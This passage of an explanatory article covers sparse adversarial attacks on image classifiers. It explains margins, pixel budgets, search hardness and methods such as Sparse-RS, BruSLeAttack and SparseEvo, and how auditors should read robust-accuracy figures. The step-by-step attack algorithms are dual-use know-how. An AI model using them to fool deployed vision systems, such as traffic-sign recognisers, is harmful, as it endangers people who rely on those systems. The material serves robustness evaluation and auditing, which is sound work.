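# Sparse adversarial attacks on computer vision: what faster attacks mean for auditing, safety assessment and disclosure

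## What is a sparse adversarial attack, and what does a robustness figure mean?

A sparse adversarial attack changes a few pixels in an image so that a computer-vision model gives a wrong answer. The altered image is an adversarial example, which is any input changed on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. Unlike other adversarial attacks, a sparse attack limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. The altered pixels often show up as bright specks, but a person still sees the same horse or stop sign. Auditors run such an attack on a set of images and report how many the model still gets right, which is the robustness figure. A weak attack can miss errors that a stronger one would find, so the figure can overstate how robust the model is.

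### Scores and the margin

The models in question are image classifiers. A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a raw score, or logit, for each class it can recognise. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. People read these as confidence scores, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

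Suppose a photo of a truck gets a logit of 7.1 for truck, 5.8 for ship and less for everything else. The margin is the score of the true class minus the best score among the wrong ones, here 1.3. For an image x with true class y and scores f,

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), taking the maximum over all classes j other than y.

The margin m is positive when the label is correct and negative when it is wrong, so an attack succeeds once m drops below 0. The margin is useful to an attacker because it changes gradually and so shows progress before the label changes. A change to the image that cuts the margin from 1.3 to 0.9 has helped, even though the model still labels the image "truck". An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if it has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

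### Counting pixels

Without a limit, the attacker could replace the truck with a picture of a ship, so every attack works under some cap on the difference between the original image and the altered one. Three measures of that difference dominate the literature, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes all three. The l0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity distance is the largest single change.

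In a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels (1,024 in all), with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in l0, l2 and l-infinity. Brightening every pixel by 0.03, which few people would notice, gives an l2 distance of 0.96 and an l-infinity distance of 0.03, but an l0 distance of 1,024. A cap on l2 or l-infinity therefore lets the attacker make small changes to every pixel, while a cap on l0, called the pixel budget k, lets the attacker change up to k pixels by any amount.

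*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives a reason to study l0 attacks: changing every pixel at once hardly resembles anything that happens to a camera, whereas a few large changes resemble failed pixels, a sticker on an object or dirt on a windscreen. The analogy is loose, because dirt lands randomly in blobs while an attack places scattered pixels with exact colours. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) gives a more literal case. Someone who disturbs a chip with a laser can alter only a handful of bits, so an attack that needs few changes suits the method.

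Papers often state the budget as a share of the image's pixels, called "sparsity", which is misleading when image sizes differ. Most results come from two image collections. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32 × 32 images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs, which researchers usually shrink to 224 × 224. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a study of defences, uses budgets of 1% and 2.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% and 0.6% on ImageNet. The ImageNet percentages are lower but allow more pixels to change, about 100 and 300 compared with 10 and 30 on CIFAR-10.

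A robustness figure also depends on what counts as one change. Carlini and Wagner, like Croce and Hein, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, count each colour value separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 things to change instead of 1,024. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, ran the same attack under both counts with a limit of 24 changes. One of their CIFAR-10 models had been trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust, a method called adversarial training. It still classified 19% of images correctly when the attack could change 24 pixels and 62% when it could change 24 colour values. The pixel limit allows more change because 24 pixels contain 72 colour values, but a reader who compares two papers without checking the unit could mistake the gap for a difference between models.

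### The search problem

Given an image x, its true label y and a budget k, the attacker looks for a set S of at most k pixels, and new colours for them, that make the margin of the altered image negative. Every colour value must lie between 0 and 1. Some attacks, including the one by Cinà and colleagues, instead look for the smallest number of pixels that must change to flip the label. An image is breakable at budget k exactly when that number is k or less.

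An attacker who changes only one pixel can try nearly every option. If each colour value may only be 0 or 1, a pixel has eight possible colours, and an image of 1,024 pixels has 8,192 one-pixel variants. Two pixels give about 34 million variants, and five give about 3 × 10¹⁷. With 20 pixels (k = 20), there are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ sets of pixels, and choosing one of eight colours for each pixel multiplies that number by about 10¹⁸. A computer that tested a billion images a second would need more than 10²⁵ years to test just one image per set. For 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, the number of sets exceeds 10¹⁷⁰.

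A problem with a huge number of options can still be easy to solve. In a linear model, each input adds its own fixed amount to the score, so an attacker can rank the inputs by how much damage each would do and change the top k, without testing combinations. In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the attacker can't rely on such a ranking. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved that deciding whether k or fewer changes can flip the output is easy for linear models but NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the simple units in most image models. This means anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

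Their proof uses vertex cover, the problem of deciding, for a set of points joined by lines, whether you can pick at most k points so that every line touches one of them. You can build a neural network with one on/off input per point, all initially off, whose output flips exactly when the switched-on points touch every line. A fast and complete method for attacking networks would therefore solve vertex cover too. The attack problem is hard even for networks with only a few layers.

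The theorem concerns yes/no inputs and the worst possible network, so it doesn't establish how hard any particular trained classifier is to attack, and many turn out to be easy. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard) and *BRUSLEATTACK* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) both call the image version of the problem NP-hard. So in practice, every attack run at realistic budgets is a heuristic that may find a set of pixels that works but may also miss one that exists.

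Large searches in machine learning usually rely on the gradient, the direction and rate at which a model's output changes with each input value. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient. Each pixel's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as its colour changes and stays at 1 however large the change becomes, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The model's scores do have a gradient, but it describes the effect of very small changes, and a sparse attack makes very large changes to a few pixels. Croce and colleagues found that projected gradient descent, which measures robustness well under l2 and l-infinity limits, does not do so under an l0 limit. They attribute this to the all-or-nothing structure of the allowed changes.

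### What the attacker can see

How an attacker searches depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients. With score-based access, the attacker submits images and sees the confidence scores, which are enough to track the margin. With decision-based access, the most limited of the three, the attacker sees only the final label and cannot track the margin. Vo et al. (2022) built a sparse attack for this last setting in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*.

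A query is one image sent to the model and one answer received. Attackers without access to the model itself can usually make only a limited number of queries, because a service may charge for them or notice an unusual stream of them. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a score-based attack as one that starts from a correctly classified image, succeeds if it reaches a negative margin, and fails if the queries run out first. Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack are both score-based. Query counts from different papers may not be comparable, since Cinà and colleagues, whose attack is white-box, include gradient computations in theirs.

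Somebody testing their own model can choose how much access the attacker has. Cinà and colleagues assume full access because they want the worst case. That is a sensible default for an audit, because a model that withstands an attacker who sees only its predicted labels may still be fooled by one who has stolen its weights. An outside tester of a commercial service often cannot choose the access level, and the resulting robustness figure then reflects the tester's access as much as the model.

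### Origins

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. This white-box method calculates how strongly each pixel affects each class score, changes the most useful pair of pixels and repeats. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale handwritten digits, it produced a chosen wrong digit 97% of the time while changing an average of 4% of the 784 pixels, or about 32. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel and used only confidence scores. They credit Nina Narodytska and a colleague with the earlier observation that one pixel can flip a label. Their search starts with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, mixes them to make 400 new ones and keeps the better of each old and new pair. It repeats this for up to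 100 rounds, or about 40,000 queries. The attack succeeded on between 23% and 35% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network, and on 16% of ImageNet images for AlexNet, an older model. Both attacks were slow, and Modas and colleagues left them out of their ImageNet comparison because they required too much computation.

### Reading robust accuracy

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 1,000 images, and it labels 900 of them correctly before any attack. The auditor then runs an attack with k = 20 on those 900, and the model mislabels 810 of them. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still labels correctly, here 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. A stronger attack lowers robust accuracy and raises the success rate.

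Another model might start with only 600 images right and lose 525 of them to the attack. Its attack success rate would be 87.5%, so it would look slightly harder to attack than the first model, but its robust accuracy would be slightly worse, at 7.5%. The comparisons differ because success rate counts only the errors the attack causes, while robust accuracy also counts the images the model already got wrong. Robust accuracy is usually more useful to somebody who has to rely on the model.

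Papers differ in which images they count. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), robust accuracy is measured over all evaluation images. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) counts successes only on images the model first classified correctly. In one paper, Croce and colleagues use correctly classified images to compare how many queries attacks need and all images to measure robustness. Cinà and colleagues treat an image the model already gets wrong as needing zero changes, so the model's ordinary mistakes count as successes for the attack.

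A robustness figure also means little without its budget k, the number of pixels the attack may change. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model still classifies 5.7% of images correctly when a strong combination of attacks can change 5 pixels, but only 0.1% when it can change 10. A robustness curve avoids relying on a single budget by plotting robust accuracy against k.

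### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The 90 images that survived in the first example may still be vulnerable. The auditor knows only that one attack, given a certain number of tries, did not find 20 pixels that work, and it left nearly all of the 10⁴¹ sets untested. A successful attack is conclusive, because anyone can feed the altered image to the model and see the wrong label. The true robust accuracy, which is the share of tested images that no choice of 20 pixels could break, is therefore at most 9%. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

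Carlini and Wagner made this argument in 2016 using the example of defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They wrote three stronger attacks, one for each distance measure. All three succeeded on 100% of the images, which showed that the low success rate had reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks.

The same thing happens with sparse attacks on a single model. The table gives results from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* for one CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist l-infinity attacks. Each attack used the same 2,000 images, k = 20, and 10,000 iterations or queries. An attack ensemble runs several attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

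| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 49.3% |
| PGD₀ | 23.7% |
| σ-zero | 23.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 7.2% |
| sparse-AutoAttack (ensemble of three) | 6.3% |
| GRS | 4.6% |
| sparse-AutoAttack and GRS together | 3.8% |

The model is the same in every row. An auditor who had only GreedyPixel would report that it withstands 20-pixel attacks on about half of all images, when the real share on this test set is at most 3.8%. The developers of GRS ran this comparison and had an interest in the result, so the ranking of the attacks should be read with some caution. The higher figures still overstate the model's robustness, because each broken image is a counterexample that anyone with the model can check.

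Even 3.8% is an upper bound on robustness, and a better attack could lower it. A lower bound requires a certified bound, which is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within the budget can change the model's answer on a given image.

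## How do attacks find the right pixels from a model's scores alone?

Someone testing a classifier hosted on a company's servers has no access to its gradients, so they must work out which pixels matter using only the confidence scores it returns. The number of queries they can make therefore limits how thorough the search can be.

### Why queries run out

Queries run quickly on the tester's own hardware. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that Sparse-RS took between 277 and 423 seconds on a single graphics card to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 10,000 queries each. Against a hosted service, the same test could need 10 million requests. At a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand queries, it would cost $10,000 for one model at one pixel budget. Vo et al. add that a service can treat a long run of similar images as a sign of fraud and cut the sender off. A sparse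 attack sends similar images by design, since its queries differ from each other in only a few pixels.

An attack could test every pixel separately and then change the k most damaging ones. Croce and colleagues calculated that trying eight extreme colours on each of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet photograph takes 401,408 queries. CornerSearch, an earlier attack, makes all of these queries before it starts combining pixels. Even with 600,000 queries per image and 50 pixels to change, it left VGG, an older convolutional network, with 18% robust accuracy. Sparse-RS left the same network with 1.8% using 10,000 queries, though on a larger set of images.

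Attackers can also estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of two slightly different images. Each pair of queries covers only one random direction in a space of 150,528 colour values, so a good estimate takes a great many queries. Croce and colleagues adapted two white-box attacks this way. With a budget of 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, the better one succeeded on 49.1% of photographs against VGG, compared with 97.6% for Sparse-RS. *Random Logit Scaling* describes gradient estimation and random search as the two common approaches to score-based attacks in general, but random search has worked much better for sparse attacks.

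### Sparse-RS

Sparse-RS dates from 2020 and is simple enough to describe in four steps.

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour, with red, green and blue each set to 0 or 1. Query the model and note the margin.
2. Restore a few of those pixels, chosen at random, to their original colours. Pick the same number of unchanged pixels and give them random extreme colours.
3. Query the new image. If the margin has fallen, keep the swap. Otherwise, undo it.
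4. Repeat until the margin drops below 0 or the queries run out, swapping fewer pixels as the search proceeds.

A targeted attack works the same way, except that instead of the margin it uses a loss that falls as the probability of the chosen wrong class rises.

Large swaps explore quickly at first, but later they are likely to remove pixels that were helping. With k = 50 and a limit of 10,000 queries, an untargeted attack on ImageNet starts by swapping about eight pixels at a time. This falls to four after 50 queries and to one after 4,000.

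The choice of extreme colours rests on an intuition that larger changes should produce a wrong label sooner. Vo and colleagues later tested this with their own attack, BruSLeAttack, using ten pixels and 500 queries on CIFAR-10. Extreme colours gave a targeted success rate of 68.2%, compared with 55.5% for colours drawn evenly from the whole range and 41.5% for colours clustered around the middle.

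It may seem odd that blind swapping gets anywhere among 10⁴¹ possible sets of pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains it with a simplified model. Suppose an image has N pixels, of which g would help the attack, and the attack succeeds once its set of k pixels contains r helpful ones. If the set already contains j of them, a one-pixel swap makes progress when it drops one of the k − j unhelpful pixels and picks up one of the g − j helpful ones still outside. The expected wait is

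k(N − k) / ((k − j)(g − j)) queries.

With N = 1,024, k = 20, g = 50 and r = 10, the first helpful pixel takes about 20 queries to find, the tenth takes about 45, and the whole search takes about 300. The search is this short because the attack undoes bad swaps and so never loses progress. If it kept every swap, it would succeed at most about once in 70 million steps.

In the model, the effects of separate pixels add up. This isn't true of neural networks in general, but it is close to true for single swaps. On the networks in that study, the effect of a swap correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the summed effects of dropping one pixel and adding the other.

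Croce and colleagues measured how many queries the attack used on ImageNet, with a limit of 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

| Goal | Pixels | Model | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 50 | VGG | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| Any wrong label | 50 | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| Any wrong label | 150 | VGG | 100% | 171 | 25 |
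| Any wrong label | 150 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| One chosen label | 150 | VGG | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| One chosen label | 150 | ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

The means are far above the medians because a few hard-to-attack images use a large share of the queries. For ResNet-50 at 50 pixels, the 5.4% of images that withstood the attack used the full 10,000 queries each and account for nearly half of the mean. An attacker who can choose which image to attack needs closer to the median number of queries, or fewer. An auditor measuring robustness has to include the hard images, so the mean is a better guide to how many queries an audit will take. Requiring one particular wrong label raises the median by a factor of 140 to 200.

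### BruSLeAttack

Vo and colleagues presented BruSLeAttack at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Sparse-RS searches for both the positions and the colours of its pixels. When a swap fails, it undoes the swap and makes no further use of the result. BruSLeAttack fixes the colours in advance and records the results of past swaps.

Before the search begins, the attack generates one random image of the same size as the original, in which every pixel has an extreme colour. This colour image never changes. For each pixel, the attack only has to decide whether to keep the original or copy the pixel from the colour image. A grid of zeros and ones, called the mask, holds these yes-or-no decisions. If x is the original, x′ the colour image and u the mask, the altered image is

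x̃ = u·x′ + (1 − u)·x,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The mask contains exactly k ones.

Vo and colleagues describe the search space as eight times smaller than that of Sparse-RS, but that is the reduction for one pixel. For a set of 20 pixels, the space is smaller by a factor of 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸. However, the best colour for a given pixel may not be available. When they offered two or four random colours per pixel instead of one, success on CIFAR-10 with ten pixels and 500 queries fell from 68.2% to 60.1% and 57.9%, respectively. The choice of random colour image matters little on average. Across ten different colour images for each of 9,000 pairs of an image and a target class, the overall success rate varied by about one percentage point at most. An individual image could still be harder to attack with one colour image than with another.

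The attack starts with ten random masks and keeps the best. In each later round, it keeps most of the mask's pixels and replaces the rest with pixels from outside the mask. As in Sparse-RS, it swaps fewer pixels over time and keeps a swap only if the loss falls. It differs from Sparse-RS in how it chooses the pixels.

Every pixel i has two counts:

- n_i goes up by one in each round in which the pixel is in the old mask, the new mask or both.
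- a_i goes up by one when the attack drops the pixel and the loss fails to fall.

If a_i is high relative to n_i, dropping the pixel has repeatedly failed to help, so the pixel is probably worth keeping. (One printed equation in the paper credits the newly added pixels instead, but the prose and the pseudocode both give the rule described here.)

The attack turns these counts into probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. The distribution has one parameter α_i for each pixel. Every parameter starts at 1, the prior, which favours no pixel over another. After each query the attack sets

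α_i = 1 + [(a_i + z)/(n_i + z) − 1],

where z = 0.01 prevents a division of zero by zero. The probability of pixel i is then

θ_i = α_i / (sum of all α_j).

The 1s in the update formula cancel, so α_i equals (a_i + z)/(n_i + z), which never exceeds 1. A standard Dirichlet update instead adds counts to the prior, so its parameters keep growing with more evidence. The method is easier to understand as a running score for each pixel than as Bayesian inference in the usual sense.

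The attack chooses which pixels to keep in the mask by drawing from the current ones in proportion to θ_i. It draws new pixels from outside the mask in proportion to θ_i × M_i, where M_i is the difference between the original and the colour image at pixel i, averaged over the three colour channels. Including M_i makes the attack less likely to use one of the k places on a pixel that already looks like its replacement, since copying it would change almost nothing.

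### One round with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An image has nine pixels, the budget is three, and the attack swaps one pixel per round. The starting mask holds pixels 1, 2 and 3, and the margin is 1.3. Four swaps have failed so far. Three dropped pixel 1 and one dropped pixel 2, and the four swaps tried adding pixels 4, 5, 6 and 7 in turn.

| Pixel | In the mask | a | n | α |
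|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 5 | 0.002 |
| 4 to 7 | no | 0 | 1 | 0.01 each |
| 8 and 9 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 each |

The attack draws two pixels to keep. Pixels 1 and 2 have much higher scores than pixel 3, so the attack drops pixel 3 about 99% of the time.

Among the candidates for the new pixel, the untried pixels 8 and 9 have the highest scores. Suppose the colour image is yellow, (1, 1, 0), at both. Pixel 8 is dark blue in the original, (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), so its colour channels would change by 0.9 on average. Pixel 9 is a dull yellow, (0.7, 0.7, 0.3), and would change by only 0.3. If pixels 4 to 7 would each change by 0.5, the attack picks pixel 8 with a probability of about 74%.

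It then queries the image with pixels 1, 2 and 8 changed. If the margin falls to 0.8, it keeps the new mask. Pixel 8 now has n = 1 and a = 0, so its α falls from 1 to 0.01, and the next round has about a 94% chance of removing it again. A new pixel is therefore tested early. If removing it doesn't lower the margin, its α rises to 0.5 and it becomes likely to stay.

If the margin rises to 1.5 instead, the attack goes back to pixels 1, 2 and 3. Pixel 3 now has a = 1 and n = 6, so its α rises from 0.002 to 0.17, the same as pixel 2's. The query didn't improve the image, but it still changed which pixel the attack is likely to drop next. Sparse-RS would have rejected the swap without using the result to choose later ones.

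### How many queries it saves

For the targeted tests on ImageNet, Vo and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs from 200 classes and attacked each with five random target classes, for 1,000 attacks in all. Croce and colleagues had used one target class per image, which Vo and colleagues argue can bias the result because some classes are easier to reach than others and may come up more than once. They attacked two convolutional ResNet-50 networks and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives success rates for the standard ResNet-50 and the transformer.

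| Model | Pixels | Queries | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 4,000 | 49.9% | 57.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 10,000 | 79.1% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 500 | 4,000 | 69.3% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 500 | 10,000 | 94.3% | 97.7% |
| ViT | 200 | 4,000 | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| ViT | 200 | 10,000 | 45.2% | 49.0% |
| ViT | 500 | 4,000 | 43.1% | 56.8% |
| ViT | 500 | 10,000 | 74.3% | 86.8% |

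BruSLeAttack was ahead in every row, but the number of queries it saved depended heavily on the pixel budget. With 500 pixels on ResNet-50, its success rate after 4,000 queries was almost as high as the 89.8% Sparse-RS reached after 8,000. With 200 pixels, it reached 69.4% after 6,000 queries, while Sparse-RS needed roughly 6,900. With 100 pixels, in a separate test on 500 pairs, the success rates after 10,000 queries were 40.4% for BruSLeAttack and 38.4% for Sparse-RS. "Twice as fast" is therefore accurate only for large budgets. A likely reason is that a large mask contains more pixels worth protecting, so a record of them is more useful.

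That record also seems to account for most of the gain. When Vo and colleagues gave Sparse-RS a fixed colour image and changed nothing else, it did slightly worse, scoring 67.3% instead of 69.3% with 500 pixels and 4,000 queries. Favouring pixels that differ most from the colour image helps mainly when the budget is small. Without that preference, BruSLeAttack scored 38.2% in the 100-pixel test, no better than Sparse-RS. With 300 pixels and 10,000 queries, the preference made no difference.

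On CIFAR-10 the lead was smaller. With ten pixels, BruSLeAttack succeeded in 42.3% of 9,000 attacks after 100 queries, against 36.2% for Sparse-RS. After 500 queries the figures were 68.2% and 66.3%. Vo and colleagues chose some of the attack's settings on the same CIFAR-10 images, and other reasonable settings scored up to about two points lower, so a two-point lead there is weak evidence that BruSLeAttack is better. It improved more clearly on the one-pixel attack of 2017. With five pixels and 1,000 queries, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 86.4% of CIFAR-10 images, against 62.3% for the older attack.

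### Defended models

The most quoted comparison uses untargeted attacks on defended models. Vo and colleagues took 500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs from 500 classes and allowed 5,000 queries for each. They tested an undefended ResNet-50, two networks adversarially trained against l-infinity and l2 attacks respectively, and Random Noise Defense, which adds a little noise to every image the model receives. The table gives the share of these images that each model still classified correctly.

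| Model | Sparse-RS, 20 pixels | BruSLeAttack, 20 pixels | Sparse-RS, 100 pixels | BruSLeAttack, 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.6% | 24.0% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| l-infinity training | 43.8% | 42.2% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| l2 training | 89.8% | 88.4% | 68.4% | 66.4% |
| Random noise | 90.8% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 42.6% |

At 100 pixels (0.2% sparsity), BruSLeAttack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 1.0% and Sparse-RS reduced it to 4.6%, a difference of 18 images out of 500. On the network trained against l-infinity attacks, the difference was two images.

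An appendix table appears to report the same test of the undefended network, since the Sparse-RS results match exactly, but BruSLeAttack does slightly worse in it. The network's accuracy under attack is 27.6% instead of 24.0% at 20 pixels, and 1.4% instead of 1.0% at 100. The attack is random, so its results will vary somewhat between runs, but the 3.6-point difference is larger than any lead BruSLeAttack had over Sparse-RS on either adversarially trained network. On this evidence, the two attacks are about equally strong against adversarially trained networks.

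Random noise can mislead both attacks. They decide whether to keep a swap by comparing two scores, and noise can make a bad swap look good or hide a good one. BruSLeAttack may have done so much better here because it also keeps a record built up over many rounds, which noise should affect less than a single comparison. A tester using only Sparse-RS would have overstated the defended model's accuracy at 100 pixels by at least 14 points.

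The type of adversarial training also made a large difference to accuracy under attack. In a CIFAR-10 test with 16 pixels and 500 queries, BruSLeAttack reduced an undefended network to 0.6% accuracy, while networks trained against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks kept 26.4%, 43.8% and 55.9% respectively. Vo and colleagues suggest that l1 training helps because a change to a few pixels stays small in l1 distance, which is the sum of all the changes. The order of the results fits this explanation, though the networks also differ in other ways.

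### Why the transformer held up better

The vision transformer was harder to fool than either ResNet. In the targeted tests, BruSLeAttack needed about 4,000 queries to reduce the ResNets to the accuracy the transformer still had after 10,000. One of the ResNets was trained on stylised images, which makes it more resistant to ordinary image corruption but gave it little or no protection against sparse attacks.

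Vo and colleagues think the explanation is attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate every part of an image to every other part from the first layers on. A convolutional network starts by combining neighbouring pixels, so a few altered pixels may distort more of what it computes. Vo and colleagues didn't test this directly, but in some of their examples the altered pixels clustered where the transformer's attention was strongest, which at least suggests that attention is involved.

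The transformer is harder to attack than the standard ResNet-50, but the gap shrinks as the attack is allowed to change more pixels. When BruSLeAttack could change 20 pixels, its untargeted attacks with 5,000 queries succeeded on 72.4% of images against the ResNet-50 and 46.7% against the transformer. With 100 pixels, the rates were 98.6% and 92.6%.

Newer results for another transformer, XCiT, show the same pattern. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that Sparse-RS, when allowed to change up to 50 pixels, left an adversarially trained XCiT with 40.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 6.5% to 9.5% for three convolutional networks with similar training. Part of that gap comes from the attack rather than the model, since a gradient attack lowered XCiT's robust accuracy to 30.5%.

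### When the model returns only a label

A company can make these attacks much harder by returning only a label, because most small changes to an image don't change the label. Vo et al.'s 2022 attack, SparseEvo, deals with this by starting from a real image of the target class, which the model already labels the way the attacker wants. It then replaces as many pixels as it can with those from the original image while keeping that label.

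SparseEvo keeps a population of masks that mark which pixels come from the starting image. In each round, it combines the best mask with two others, removes a random fraction of the starting image's pixels from the result, and queries the model with the new image. If the new mask does better than the worst one in the population, it replaces that mask. In one example, changing 78 of the 50,176 pixels in an image of a traffic light made the model label it "street sign".

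Attacks need many more queries when they don't have the model's scores. Vo and colleagues compared their two attacks, SparseEvo, which works without scores, and BruSLeAttack, which uses them. In targeted tests on ImageNet, BruSLeAttack did significantly better with 10,000 queries than SparseEvo did with 20,000. It also did better on CIFAR-10, with 500 queries against 2,000. If the scores explain the whole difference, an attack without them needs more than twice as many queries on ImageNet and more than four times as many on CIFAR-10.

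BruSLeAttack's advantage over SparseEvo probably comes partly from its search method, not only from its access to scores. When Vo and colleagues adapted SparseEvo to use scores and a fixed colour image, its success rate on CIFAR-10 with ten pixels and 500 queries was 54.8%, compared with 68.2% for BruSLeAttack. Still, an auditor who can persuade a company to provide scores will get a much more thorough test for the same number of queries.

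### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Recent work has mostly tried to guide the search better or reduce the number of options it has to try. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ranks pixels by likely importance using gradients from a surrogate, a second model that the attacker owns. The attack works down the list, tries all eight extreme values for each pixel on the target model and keeps the best, so the margin never gets worse. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries. A full pass over an ImageNet photograph would take 401,408, as many as CornerSearch's first phase, so the attack depends on a ranking good enough to let it stop early.

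Wang and colleagues report state-of-the-art success rates for GreedyPixel, but they don't cap the number of pixels it can change. They limit only how far each pixel may move, or set no limit at all. GreedyPixel does badly under a fixed pixel budget. On five ImageNet models at 50 pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports robust accuracies of 19% to 59% under GreedyPixel, compared with 5% to 40% under Sparse-RS. GreedyPixel uses the unaltered image to decide the order in which it changes pixels and never revises that order, which is a serious handicap if the best pixels to change depend on which others have already changed.

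*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) replaces scattered pixels with small tilted rectangles that cover 1% to 2% of the image. A few numbers describe each rectangle, so the attack has far less to search than if it had to position hundreds of separate pixels. It adds rectangles one at a time and then refines them. Gupta and colleagues report high success with few queries and much shorter running times than patch attacks. The rectangles look like scratches or pen marks, which are easier to imagine on a real object than scattered dots. But 1% to 2% of an ImageNet image is 500 to 1,000 pixels, and the paper compares STROKE with patch attacks, so the results don't show whether it would beat BruSLeAttack at the same budget.

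Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which changes work. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) traces this work from a 2024 attack on classifiers and object detectors to a 2026 extension for semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel in a scene. *SegPAR* (2026) also attacks segmentation models, using only their labels. *RLGPA* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to label-only attacks. It treats Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack as related work but not as fair comparisons, because a list of scores contains more information than a label. Query counts from the two settings therefore aren't directly comparable.

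None of this has clearly replaced the older score-based attacks. The broadest recent comparison at fixed pixel budgets, in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, includes Sparse-RS but not BruSLeAttack, so it doesn't show which of the two is better on current robust models. The paper also introduces an attack called GRS, which beat or matched Sparse-RS on all of the paper's 18 main tests. But GRS needs gradients, so an outside tester who sees only scores can't use it.

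## How do attacks with access to gradients save time?

A developer testing their own model, or an auditor with a copy of its weights, can compute gradients as well as scores. The computer runs the network forwards to get the margin, then backwards once to get the margin's gradient for every colour value. The backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so a query with its gradient takes about as much as three. For an ImageNet photograph, this gives an estimate of how changing each of the 50,176 pixels would affect the margin. An attacker with only the scores would need hundreds of thousands of queries to test every pixel.

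Suppose a pixel has the colour (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and the gradient of the margin there is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.4). The margin should fall if red rises and if green and blue drop, so the most damaging extreme colour is probably pure red, (1, 0, 0). Red would change by 0.8, green by −0.5 and blue by −0.9. The predicted change in the margin is the sum of each change multiplied by its gradient, which is −0.24 − 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.65. The attacker can repeat this calculation for every pixel and rank the pixels by predicted damage.

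### FastJSMA: an old attack with fewer gradients

JSMA, a saliency-map attack from 2015, already ranked pixels by their gradients. It was slow because it computed a separate gradient for every class and then scored every pair of pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has 523,776 pairs. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) removed most of that work.

A backward pass takes no more computation for the gradient of a weighted sum of class scores than for the gradient of one score. FastJSMA therefore combines the classes first and computes two gradients instead of one per class. The first shows how to lower the score of the current class while raising that of one candidate wrong class. The second shows how to lower the current class's score while raising those of all the others together. The attack rescales the two gradients, adds them, ignores pixels with a small total and changes those with the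 largest. If the first candidate class doesn't work, it tries the next most likely one, up to 10 on the CIFAR collections and 32 on ImageNet.

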